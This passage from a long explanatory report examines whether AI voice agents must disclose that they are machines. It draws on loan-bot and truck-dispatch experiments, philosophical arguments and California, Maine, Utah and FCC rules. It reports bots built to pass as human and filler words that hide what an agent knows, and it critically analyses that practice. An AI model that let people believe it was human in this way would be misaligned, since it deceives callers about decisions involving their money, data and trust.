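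However, some drivers may not have understood the disclosure. The Chinese phrase the bot used literally means "intelligent customer service", and in its next turn the bot called itself "the dispatcher", which sounds like a person's job. A driver who heard this from a voice that said "that, uh" could easily have thought he was talking to a human. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask drivers afterwards who they thought had called.

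*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school at Xu's university, says that human-sounding speech helped about as much with disclosure as without it. That is true of drivers' interest. The fillers in that speech made up for the responses lost to disclosure, but disclosure still reduced responses by 5.5 points among drivers who heard them.

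Adding interjections to the filler words reduced interest by about six points. The version with filler words alone was the only one that significantly increased strong interest.

Xu and colleagues think that human-sounding speech makes drivers trust the bot more. They cite their finding that filler words raised the share of drivers who gave the bot information by about 11 points. But some of what looks like trust may be ordinary politeness. In one of their sample calls, the driver says he no longer drives the route, which would normally finish the business of the call. The bot then asks where his truck is, whether it is empty, where his load is going and when he will arrive. It begins several of these questions with "huh", which keeps the conversation open as "by the way" would, and he answers all of them. The answers could still benefit him, since the platform can use them to find him a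 more suitable load.

The platform later adopted the human-sounding speech. Among 572 drivers the bot called both before and after the change, responses rose by about seven points and interest by 12. This comparison has no control group, so other changes at the platform could explain part of the rise.

### Why loan customers reacted more strongly

The two headline figures, 79.7% and 11%, measure different things, but the results differ greatly even on similar measures. Disclosure made more than half of the loan customers hang up, while the drivers' response rate fell by only 11 points. Disclosure also eliminated most of the loan sales but did not reduce the drivers' interest.

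The most likely reason is that the drivers had signed up to hear about paid work and the bot was offering them some, while the loan customers hadn't asked for another loan. The drivers also risked less by talking to a machine, because a person would negotiate the price later. Loan customers had to commit during the call, within about a minute according to Choi and colleagues. The platform's softer wording probably helped too, and people may have become more used to voice bots between the two experiments.

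Job interviews support the idea that people tolerate an AI caller when they want what it offers. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, only 3.2% of candidates ended the AI interview because they disliked talking to an AI, while 8% of interviews ended because the system failed. An applicant who needs a job may put up with an interviewer they dislike, so the 3.2% understates how many people objected. But 78% of applicants picked the AI when they could choose, which is harder to explain as tolerance.

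### An interviewer that offers a way out

A survey call offers the person much less than a call about a job or a load. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer that introduced itself as an AI and gave people the chance to stop. The interviewer called 104 members of an American survey panel, and 70 picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, 11 answered at least one question but didn't finish (27% of those who started), and 30 completed the survey (43% of those who picked up).

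Of those who picked up, 41% left during the introduction. This is striking because they should have been easy to persuade. They had joined a panel that pays for completed surveys, had chosen to answer by phone and had not opted out of automated calls. But every call included the disclosure and the offer to stop, so the study can't show how many people left because the caller was an AI. Some may have been busy and welcomed the chance to stop.

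The results also depended on how well the AI talked. In an earlier round with the same 104 people, it stuttered, paused for long stretches and sometimes misheard answers, and 58% of those who picked up left during the introduction. The team fixed many of these faults before the second round. The rounds used different questions and different days of the week, so the better AI may not explain the whole change. But the AI told people what it was in both rounds, so the share who leave after a disclosure can vary.

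Of the people who finished the second survey, 86% rated it neutral or better. This figure excludes the 40 who picked up but didn't finish. A few respondents gave the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them in full. Leybzon and colleagues suspect that people feel less accountable to a machine, although they had no human interviewer for comparison.

### Would a better explanation help?

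People might stay on the line if the agent told them why an AI was calling. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered University of Cologne trial designed to test this on calls that arrange appointments for a large technology company. The researchers planned to call 8,000 customers and give half of them an extra sentence about the benefit of using an AI, such as an earlier appointment. The calls were due to end in December 2025, but the registry entry still showed no results in June 2026.

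In the ordinary introduction, the agent gives its name and the reason for the call. If it doesn't also say that it is an AI, the extra sentence will both disclose that the caller is an AI and justify using one, so the trial won't separate the two effects. The plan also puts everyone the company calls on a given day into the same group. Because the trial was to last 26 days, it is closer to a comparison of 26 days than of 8,000 customers.

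Companies that sell or promote voice agents are more confident. Everything PR, an industry news site, says that customers are no less satisfied when brands disclose clearly and make it easy to reach a human. It offers no data, and even a correlation would be weak evidence, because companies that disclose well probably run better phone lines in other ways. Oriserve's *59% of Consumers Will Trust an AI Voice Agent*, a vendor's blog post, cites a survey of 1,000 North American consumers in which only 11% said they would hang up on learning that they weren't talking to a person. But respondents were predicting their own behavior, on calls about a problem they wanted solved, as in call C. On real calls about a loan people hadn't asked for, more than five times that share hung up.

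### Prejudice, or consent based on a mistake?

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to "a subjective human perception against machines". They argue that the bot was objectively competent and that customers found it less knowledgeable only when they knew it was a bot. On this view, disclosure harms customers who would have benefited from the loan but turned it down out of prejudice. Luo also told INFORMS that bots could make products cheaper by saving on labour, though a lender could keep the savings instead.

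A laboratory experiment from the same year gives this view some support. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players earn more if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Some played with a person and some with a bot, and the researchers didn't always tell them truthfully which it was. When people thought the bot was human, they cooperated with it more than they did with human partners. When they knew it was a bot, they cooperated less, and the bot lost this advantage. This drop isn't necessarily prejudice, because cooperating also earns money for the partner, and it is reasonable to care less about enriching a program than a person. But it may be partly prejudice, since refusing to work with a partner who would have cooperated costs the player money too.

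Thinking that a bot has less empathy isn't obviously prejudice either. In *Emotion vs. information*, Jing, Xu and colleagues compared AI and human callers at a large securities company. They concluded that the AI's ability to give information well can make potential customers more interested, while its lack of empathy can make them less so. A loan customer may be wrong to assume that a bot doesn't know the terms, but has a good reason to care who is calling if they want to talk to somebody who understands what another year of debt would be like.

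The other explanation is that many customers agreed only because they thought a person was asking. If four-fifths of sales disappear when customers learn that the caller is a bot, most of those sales depended on customers not knowing. That holds even if they had poor reasons for caring, and whether the silence was wrong is a separate moral question. Disclosure may also have made it easier to refuse, since few people worry about offending a bot the way they might worry about offending an adviser who has just admitted to earning a commission. If so, some of the lost sales were loans that customers never wanted but would have accepted out of politeness, under added pressure from a 24-hour deadline.

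Sales figures can't show which explanation is right. A better test would check whether people who bought from an undisclosed bot later cancelled, regretted or failed to repay their loans more often than people who bought from a disclosed one. Sales stayed high among customers whom the bot told only after they had decided, so few of them seem to have backed out on the spot, as they might have if they felt tricked. But withdrawing from an agreement is harder than refusing one, and these customers had only a moment to react.

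In the example of 1,000 calls, up to 56 of the 80 lost sales came from people who hung up before considering the offer, so their decision shows little about whether the loan would have suited them. At least 24 came from people who stayed on the line, and either explanation could account for those. Prejudice is less convincing as a full explanation because the truck drivers who wanted work were just as interested when a machine offered it. A lender whose sales collapse after disclosure should at least consider that customers didn't much want the loan.

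## Is it wrong for a machine to let a stranger think it is human?

Luo and colleagues tested a loan bot whose voice alone kept 97% of customers from noticing that it was a machine, so it did not have to claim to be human. If it was wrong for the bot not to disclose this, the people who designed it and set it to make calls are at fault, because software can't be guilty of anything. There are three arguments that it was wrong: silence deceives the person called, withholds a fact they could use, and damages trust in everyone else who phones. Each argument has weak points, and they support slightly different rules.

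### Silence that misleads

The argument from deception runs as follows:

1. People who hear a human-sounding voice on the phone normally assume that a human is speaking.
2. The deployer chose the voice, knows what people will assume and gains from it.
3. Anyone who creates a false belief for gain and leaves it uncorrected deceives, even without saying anything false.
4. Deception is wrong without a good enough reason.
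5. So a deployer whose human-sounding agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI does wrong, unless it has such a reason.

The first premise still holds for many people. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who got a sales call from "Daniel" and took several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI.

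The third premise is more open to dispute, because callers don't usually owe strangers an account of themselves. A human telemarketer, for example, needn't mention that he hates the job. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher describes a theory by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which a speaker deceives by breaking the standing norms of conversation to serve some ulterior end. Danaher extends this to other signals, such as a robot's appearance and behaviour, and a voice is the same kind of signal. An agent with a flat metallic voice could say nothing about itself and mislead almost nobody. The fault lies in combining a human voice with silence about being a machine, so a deployer can fix it by changing either one.

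Danaher himself doubts that a human-like signal is deceptive just because a machine produces it. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels, so people should treat a robot that consistently acts as if it cares as though it does care. Even if he is right about feelings, this doesn't excuse the loan bot, because patient behaviour can't make software human. Danaher also wants the behaviour to be rich and consistent before anyone relies on it, and a two-minute call provides little evidence of that.

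A better objection is that the first premise may stop being true. Once most business calls come from machines, people will assume the caller is a machine, and one that doesn't identify itself will mislead nobody. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and requiring the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He named it partly after a British law of 1865 that made someone walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Parliament dropped that rule in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society might also repeal his once AI is normal.

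The philosopher Evan Selinger is less sure that people will adapt. In *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he responds to those who expect people to get used to human-like AI as they got used to fiction. Filmgoers choose the film, know that the monster can't reach them, and go home when it ends. Someone who answers the phone hasn't agreed to take part in a fiction. But this only shows that adapting will be harder, so the objection could still hold in the future. For a long time, people will probably hear both humans and machines and be unsure which is which. A machine that didn't identify itself would then mislead them less, but they would still lack a fact they might want.

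### A fact people can use

The argument from choice doesn't depend on what the person assumed:

1. Whether the caller is a machine can reasonably affect what people reveal, how patient they are and how they regard a promise.
2. Anyone who asks another person for a decision, and can easily supply a fact that bears on it, should do so.
3. An agent can supply this fact in one sentence.
4. So it should, before the person makes any of these decisions.

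Patience is the clearest example of the first premise. A restaurant host who waits while a caller checks a date is being considerate to someone whose time is also passing. An agent has no time of its own to lose, so if she knew she was talking to one, she might fairly ask it to call back after the lunch rush. Knowing that the caller is a machine could also make people share more or less personal information. Some would say less to software that may keep an exact transcript. Others would say more because they would feel less judged, as people who imagined owing money did with an AI debt collector.

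Promises are a harder case. A borrower owes the debt whoever calls, but the Chinese borrowers' weaker promises to an AI suggest that people feel an extra, personal obligation to a human caller. A lender that hides the fact that its caller is a machine benefits from that obligation even though the borrower has no human to let down.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites a related argument by Marchegiani that false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities undermine autonomy because they lead people to apply social rules that don't fit. Marchegiani adds that this can happen even when people know they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure therefore doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they have been told.

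Some would object that telling people they are talking to a machine will mostly feed prejudice. Few people think human callers should have to announce their race or religion, because listeners might hold it against them. But keeping quiet about race protects a person who has a claim to fair treatment. A loan bot has no such claim, and a lender's wish to make a sale doesn't deserve the same protection. If customers wrongly think the bot doesn't know the loan terms, the lender can have the bot show that it does, or offer them a human.

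The objection is much stronger when the agent acts for someone with a claim on the person called. The Meta employee whose insurer kept hanging up on Muse was a paying customer, and a person who can't easily use a phone might depend on such an agent. Disclosure can keep these people from getting a service they are owed. That gives businesses a duty not to hang up on every machine, but it doesn't justify concealment, because the agent can say whose agent it is and bring the user onto the line.

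An agent should say it is an AI even in a one-minute booking call. At 150 words a minute, "I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Lopez" takes about three seconds, so the agent loses little time if the host doesn't care, and the fact matters to any host who would hang up on hearing it. Still, an undisclosed booking call wrongs the host much less than an undisclosed loan sale wrongs a customer.

People can also stop paying attention to notices, as they have with cookie banners. Walsh compared his rule to the announcement that a call is being recorded, which many people now barely hear. But a disclosure only has to tell people how to take what follows, not alarm them, and familiar wording may do this well. Notices become less effective when they are long or appear where nobody needs them. EPIC, an American privacy group, would require disclosure on calls likely to confuse people about whether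 they are speaking to a human, which would spare people some pointless warnings.

### The cost to other callers

The argument from trust concerns people who aren't on the call:

1. Strangers on the phone get courtesy and belief partly because people assume they are human.
2. Each hidden machine that people discover weakens this assumption.
3. The deployer keeps the gain from hiding it, while everyone who makes calls shares the loss.
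4. So deployers owe disclosure to other callers as well as to the person called.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument against letting machines pass as people in his 2023 essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People", which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. Forged banknotes harm people who never handle one, because they make everyone doubt their money. Dennett thought machines passing as people would damage trust in the same way, even if people learned to detect them. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people and "passing along" counterfeits. He also wanted to mark such machines with something like the pattern that protects most currencies from copying.

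Dennett's largest fears, for democracy and civilisation, are about mass persuasion and have little to do with calls to book a table. The evidence for the smaller claim is suggestive. Futurism describes Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express and is regularly asked if she is an AI. She sometimes coughs or giggles to show that she isn't. But many of her callers have just struggled through an automated menu, so some of their suspicion may come from machines that never passed as human. Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2023) that suspicion about who is speaking disrupts shared understanding, and that this may affect how humans talk to each other. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, warns of long-term damage to cooperation. None of these writers has measured how far disclosure would reduce the damage.

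Scammers won't disclose, of course. Suppose that of 100 calls with human-sounding voices, 60 come from humans, 35 from honest companies' agents and 5 from scammers' agents. If no agent discloses, a voice has a 60% chance of being human. If the honest agents do, the chance for a voice that says nothing about being an AI is:

$$\frac{60}{60+5} \approx 92\%$$

Honest companies can therefore restore much of the trust by themselves. But a reader of Schneier's blog (discussed below) pointed out that rules only honest companies follow may leave people more exposed to criminals. In the example, people would have better reason to think that an undisclosed voice was human, and the only undisclosed machines left would belong to scammers. This objection is partly right. People would need to remember that a human voice doesn't prove the caller is honest, though that was already true when all the scammers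 were human.

Public suspicion already harms people who speak through synthetic voices. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices. Bank staff hung up on one of them, Kadeem, because they thought he was an AI, and he fears that laws to detect AI will make victims of people like him. Another, John, has given major speeches, after which people asked how the "so called machine" knew what to say.

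A disclosure rule can exempt people who speak through assistive devices if it is based on who chose the words rather than what made the sound. In comments to the American telecoms regulator, the consumer law group NCLC (2024) recommended excluding assistive-device voices that transmit a disabled person's own words. But a legal definition won't stop a bank clerk from hanging up. If AI agents reliably identified themselves, a synthetic voice that didn't would more likely belong to a person, so people might be more willing to listen to Kadeem. But the rule might also make people more alert to artificial voices and less willing to listen to him.

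### Up front, on request or in the voice

A deployer can disclose in a sentence at the start, in an answer when someone asks, or through a voice that is audibly artificial.

| Form | Whom it protects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front disclosure | People who suspect nothing, before they reveal or agree to anything | People who mishear the opening or join the call later |
| Disclosure on request | People who are suspicious enough to ask | People who suspect nothing, or think it rude to ask |
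| Audibly artificial voice | Anyone who recognises the effect, at any point in the call | People who take it for a bad line or can't hear it well |

Disclosure on request is the weakest of these on its own. If only the loan customers who noticed something had asked, disclosure would have reached at most 30 in 1,000. Asking is also awkward, because "are you a robot?" is insulting if the caller is human. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) distinguishes explicit deception, in which someone asks a machine and it doesn't confirm that it is non-human, from implicit deception, in which nobody has asked. A duty to answer honestly prevents only the explicit kind. That duty is still the minimum, because a person who asks has shown that the answer matters to them. An evasive answer also fails to meet it, as when Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was human and it replied, "I'm an assistant. That's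 all that matters."

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier propose that every talking AI disclose what it is through the sound of its voice. The voice would pass through a ring modulator, which multiplies its sound wave by a steady low tone. A 30 Hz tone, for example, splits the 200 Hz part of a voice into parts at 170 Hz and 230 Hz. The effect is the buzz of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Raghavan and Schneier suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. People could recognise the effect within a second, in any language, and software can add it during a live call.

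They say the buzz doesn't make speech harder to understand, but some of their readers disagreed. Several thought the samples sounded like a poor connection, a serious fault in a signal meant for phone calls, and a reader with imperfect hearing found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow. A host also can't tell from a buzz whose agent is calling. And it could lead people to assume that an odd voice means a machine, the mistake Kadeem's bank made. Another reader suggested making AI voices less expressive instead, which would be more pleasant to hear but less distinctive.

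Disclosure at the start of a conversation leaves the fewest gaps. The main gap is that some people miss the opening, but they can still find out if the agent answers honestly when asked. An artificial-sounding voice would also protect people who wouldn't think to ask, but at present it would disadvantage people who have poor hearing or use speech devices too much to be a good general rule.

### Is an "um" dishonest?

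An agent that has introduced itself as an AI can still hesitate and murmur like a person. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes the human qualities people read into a machine from those developers build into it. Developers are responsible for these fillers because they build them in.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) classifies types of "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which human-like features mislead people about a machine. It builds on work by Margot Kaminski and colleagues, who imagined a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. People relax without thinking when someone looks away. They may react just as automatically to a voice agent's "um", even after being told it is a machine.

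Danaher splits such cases in two. A machine may seem to have an ability or feeling that it lacks, or it may conceal an ability that it has. He considers concealment much worse, and the robot with the hidden camera is an example of it. This helps to sort fillers by what they tell the listener:

- An "um" during processing tells the listener to wait, and there is something to wait for. It is close to honest.
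- An "mm-hmm" suggests that the agent has followed what the person said. It is misleading if the speech recognition has failed.
- A pause that engineers add to make an answer seem considered, as Google did with Duplex, suggests an effort that isn't taking place.
- A "let me see, um" from a lender's agent that already has the customer's repayment history and a chosen offer conceals what the agent knows. It is the worst of these.

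Fillers also affect how certain a speaker sounds. Research reviewed in *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) found that synthetic speech seemed more confident without fillers and least confident with them in mid-sentence. An agent could therefore use an "um" honestly when it isn't sure it heard a date correctly, but it would mislead the listener by saying "um" before a price it knows exactly.

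Selinger's later rule is stricter. He would allow only the human-like qualities that a system needs to do its job, and would make developers justify the rest. They would have to show, for example, that an "um" works better than a plain "one moment". The truck drivers' greater interest in a bot with fillers, even after disclosure, gives companies some justification, but it shows a benefit to the platform more clearly than one to the drivers. Babel and colleagues are more permissive. They accept human-like features for most uses if the system is open about being a machine. They think a system needs a strong reason to act like an agent with its own aims without making its nature clear. Helping a child learn is such a reason, but selling a loan is not.

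### What the three calls require

In call B, where a lender's agent offers a new loan, all three arguments apply fully. The customer didn't ask for the call, and the decision could cost them money for a year or more. The agent should say it is a machine before it asks "How are you today?", because the courtesy starts to influence the customer as soon as they answer. It should say so again before they agree to anything, in case they missed it. The lender's main reason for staying silent is that it would lose sales, but that can't excuse the deception if the deception produced those sales.

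In call A, the wrong to any one host is small, but a popular assistant can repeat it in millions of calls, so the effect on trust matters more. The agent should say that it is an AI and name the person who wants the table. If it does, an "um" while it processes the host's answer does little harm.

In call C, the customer has phoned a company about a wrong bill and may well expect a machine, so an AI that doesn't identify itself misleads them less than in call B. They still need to know it is an AI to decide whether to explain the whole problem now or ask for a person first. Walsh imagined a notice that let callers press 1 to reach a human. Without such an option, customers who can't get their bill corrected elsewhere can do very little with the knowledge that they are talking to an AI.

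## When does the law require a machine to identify itself?

No federal law in the United States specifically requires an AI voice agent to tell the person it calls that it is a machine. Federal law deals instead with whether the person consented to calls in an artificial voice. Some states have their own disclosure rules, so the lender's agent in call B must identify itself in Maine, must do so only when asked in Utah, and may never have to in California. The European Union has had a general disclosure rule since 2 August 2026.

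### California's 2018 bot law

California passed its bot law less than five months after the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a company breaks the law only if all of these are true:

1. It uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are not, or hardly ever, the work of a person.
2. The bot communicates online with someone in California.
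3. The company intends to mislead that person about the bot being artificial.
4. It does so in order to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication.
5. It wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The word "online" probably excludes most voice agents. The law limits the term to public-facing websites, web applications and digital applications. An ordinary phone call is none of these. A prosecutor could argue that the agent's software runs on the internet, but the definition depends on where the bot appears, and the customer in call B encounters it on the phone. If the lender made the same offer in a WhatsApp chat, the second condition would be much easier to satisfy.

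A prosecutor also has to prove what the company intended. Google's engineers could have pointed out that Duplex's fillers covered processing time and made calls more comfortable. A company that never thought about disclosure might not have intended to mislead anyone, even if its bot fooled almost everyone.

The fourth condition is stricter still, because a company can hide that its bot is a bot while telling the truth about what it sells. Luo and colleagues' loan bot concealed that it was a bot, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it gave false information about the loan. A prosecutor could argue that the speaker's identity is part of the content, but the law lists identity and content separately, which suggests that legislators meant two different things.

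The last condition excludes call C, where the customer wants a bill corrected, unless the agent also tries to sell something.

A company avoids liability by disclosing that its bot is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people, but the law doesn't specify when the company must make it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a bot that disclosed only after customers had decided whether to buy kept nearly all its sales. A company that did the same could claim the law's protection, but it would struggle to show that such a late disclosure was reasonably designed to inform people.

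The law sets no penalty of its own and names no enforcer, so the state would have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. The law has led to no prominent enforcement case, which is unsurprising because a prosecutor has to prove so much and a company can protect itself with a one-sentence disclosure.

Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to strengthen the law in 2025 with a bill, AB 410. It would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June, but a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August.

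### California's rule for automated calls

A separate California law does cover phone calls made by automatic dialing-announcing devices, which dial stored or generated numbers and play a recorded message. Before the device starts, a live human must say who is calling and why, and ask whether the person agrees to hear the message. A 2024 amendment, described in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 2905* (2024), also requires the human to tell the person if the recording uses an artificial voice, including any voice that AI has generated or significantly altered.

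If this applied to AI voice agents, it would protect people well. A person would tell them about the artificial voice before the conversation began, and they could refuse. It would also remove most of the savings from using an agent, since a person would have to introduce every call.

But the amendment refers to a "prerecorded message", and a modern voice agent generates its replies during the call. A court might decide that a fixed opening line counts as a recording, but the law fits a robocall much better. Gemini calls Californian businesses without a human introduction, so Google presumably thinks the law doesn't apply to it. The amendment may therefore cover recordings that few people would mistake for a live caller but not agents that fool almost everyone.

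### California's new law on customer service

On 28 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1609, which is much closer to what the customer in call C needs. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), sets no start date, so under California's usual rule the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to think the chatbot is human, the business must also clearly disclose that it isn't. Nobody has to prove that the company intended to mislead. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice agent has to say aloud that it isn't human, and a notice on the company's website isn't enough.

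Customers also get a way to reach a human during business hours, for example by asking the agent. The company must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

These limits are generous to companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), says "everybody hates" such chatbots. It cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI immediately. But fewer than a quarter of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. A company could therefore comply with the law with a 14-minute queue that most customers would abandon. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), required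 human support within five minutes.

That version also applied the disclosure rule to any company whose customer service chatbot was available to people in California. The final revenue threshold makes sense for the duty to provide human staff, which a small company might struggle to afford. But a small lender can add "I'm an AI assistant" to its agent's opening line at almost no cost, so the threshold makes less sense for disclosure.

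The law doesn't cover every call about a wrong bill. It exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' billing communications, and some phone and water services that already follow state service rules. It also excludes lines that a company reserves for its employees or other businesses.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The penalties could become serious if courts treated every undisclosed call as a separate violation, but the law's text is unclear on this.

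It is unclear whether AB 1609 covers call B. Its definition of customer service includes service to existing customers relating to a sale, which could cover a call offering a loan renewal. The California Bankers Association opposed the bill, so banks evidently expected it to affect them. But a court could decide that an unsolicited sales call isn't customer service.

### Maine and Utah

Maine's 2025 law is simpler and broader. A business may not use a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells the consumer that they aren't. The law covers speech as well as text, has no revenue threshold and applies even if the business doesn't intend to mislead anyone. It therefore covers calls B and C. It probably doesn't cover call A, because the restaurant host is working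 and isn't the consumer in the transaction.

Since 2024, Utah has mainly required disclosure when a person asks. Under its current rules, which the legislature narrowed in 2025, a business using generative AI with a consumer must say so if the person clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. People in licensed occupations must disclose their use of AI at the start of certain high-risk exchanges, such as those that collect sensitive information and give advice on important decisions. A business can protect itself from enforcement by having its AI identify itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

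Utah's general rule does little for people who don't suspect they are talking to a machine, but a business can't avoid liability under the state's consumer protection laws by blaming the AI for what it said. A Utah lender, for example, is responsible if its AI agent misstates the terms of a loan.

### Consent to an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, the main federal law on robocalls, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", which at the time usually meant a recording. A company using a conversational agent might have argued that its calls were different because the agent could listen and respond like a human caller.

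The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, rejected that argument in February 2024. It ruled that the restrictions cover AI technologies that generate human voices, as reported in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). They apply even when a live worker controls the voice. The FCC refused to make an exception for technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", according to the ruling as quoted in the Texas Bankers Association's *FCC rules consent required for AI use* (2024).

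Courts don't have to accept that ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts can interpret the TCPA for themselves. But "artificial" naturally describes a voice that software generates, so a company would take a considerable risk by relying on a court to disagree.

The TCPA's requirements depend on the type of phone and the purpose of the call. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that a caller needs prior consent to call a mobile phone with an artificial voice, except in an emergency. If the call advertises something, the consent must be in writing. Advertising calls to home landlines also need written consent, but other calls to landlines generally don't. These rules protect businesses mainly on their mobile phones.

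So in call A, the agent can phone the restaurant's landline without consent. A dog groomer who takes bookings on her mobile has a stronger claim that the agent needs her consent first. Google could reply that she agreed to calls about bookings when she advertised the number for them. The TCPA treats the restaurant worker and the groomer differently because of their phones, although the agent interrupts both in the same way.

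In call B, the lender needs written consent, but the customer may have given it years earlier in the loan paperwork. The FCC acknowledged in its 2024 proposal on AI calls, discussed below, that many large companies hold such consents and rely on them for huge numbers of calls. Someone who agreed to "artificial or prerecorded" calls may have pictured a recorded payment reminder, and might not recognise a fluent AI agent as what they agreed to.

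The TCPA matters to companies because people can sue over unlawful calls, for $500 each or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In the example based on Luo and colleagues' results, a lender whose agent disclosed at the start needed about 4,900 calls to sell 100 renewals. Without valid consent, the lender could owe:

$$4{,}900 \times \$500 = \$2.45 \text{ million}$$

That is $24,500 per loan sold, a strong reason for an identifiable lender to get consent. Scammers have less to fear, because neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of 2023's penalties that year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

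### The FCC's disclosure proposal

A company can have valid consent to call people and still let them think its agent is human. Federal rules require the company to identify itself at the start of an artificial-voice call, but not to say that the voice is artificial. "Hello, this is Anna from Northside Loans" could meet this requirement even if Anna is software.

The FCC proposed to change this in August 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* would require callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of every call. Companies asking for written consent would also have to state that it covers AI calls. The FCC asked for views on adding a special tone, an idea similar to Raghavan and Schneier's later proposal for a buzzing voice.

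The proposal would exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use artificial voices, as long as they aren't selling anything. Without the exemption, the TCPA's consent requirement can apply even when someone uses a speech device to phone a friend's mobile.

It would leave out call C. The FCC limited its definition of an AI-generated call to outbound calls, partly because the TCPA doesn't cover technology that answers the phone. A national rule for customer service lines would therefore need a different law.

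The proposal hasn't become a rule. Bills on the same subject were pending in Congress in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. H.R. 1027 would require disclosure when robocalls use AI to emulate a human, and H.R. 334 would write into statute that standards for artificial-voice messages cover AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also describes a Senate bill that would require call-centre agents to say at once whether they are AI and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request, which would help in call C.

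### New rules on opting out

In autumn 2026 the FCC changed its rules on how people withdraw consent to robocalls, but it did not require machines to identify themselves. The FCC's draft order of 9 September, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), does not mention AI in its reasoning or its new rules. The new rules still affect AI voice agents because the FCC counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall.

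The FCC adopted the changes and released the final order on 1 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), they were due to take effect on 25 November. Companies previously had to accept any reasonable request to stop calling. They can now choose one method for these requests, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way if they clearly announce the method during the call.

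Suppose an AI agent calls a borrower with payment reminders and mentions that people can opt out online. Under the new rules, the lender can keep calling even if the borrower says, "Please don't call me again." The agent can understand that request and pass it on, but the rules give the lender no reason to let it do so. They might be understandable for a recording, which can't hear the request.

The borrower has more protection on sales calls. An artificial-voice sales call must let people opt out by voice or pressing a key, and a single opt-out ends all automated sales calls from that company. The customer in call B can therefore leave without having to out-argue the agent. For informational calls, a company can limit an opt-out to the type of call that prompted it, so a borrower who stops payment reminders might still get other notices.

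The FCC has also considered a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, to let political callers use artificial voices on mobile phones without prior consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of deepfakes that copy recognisable voices.

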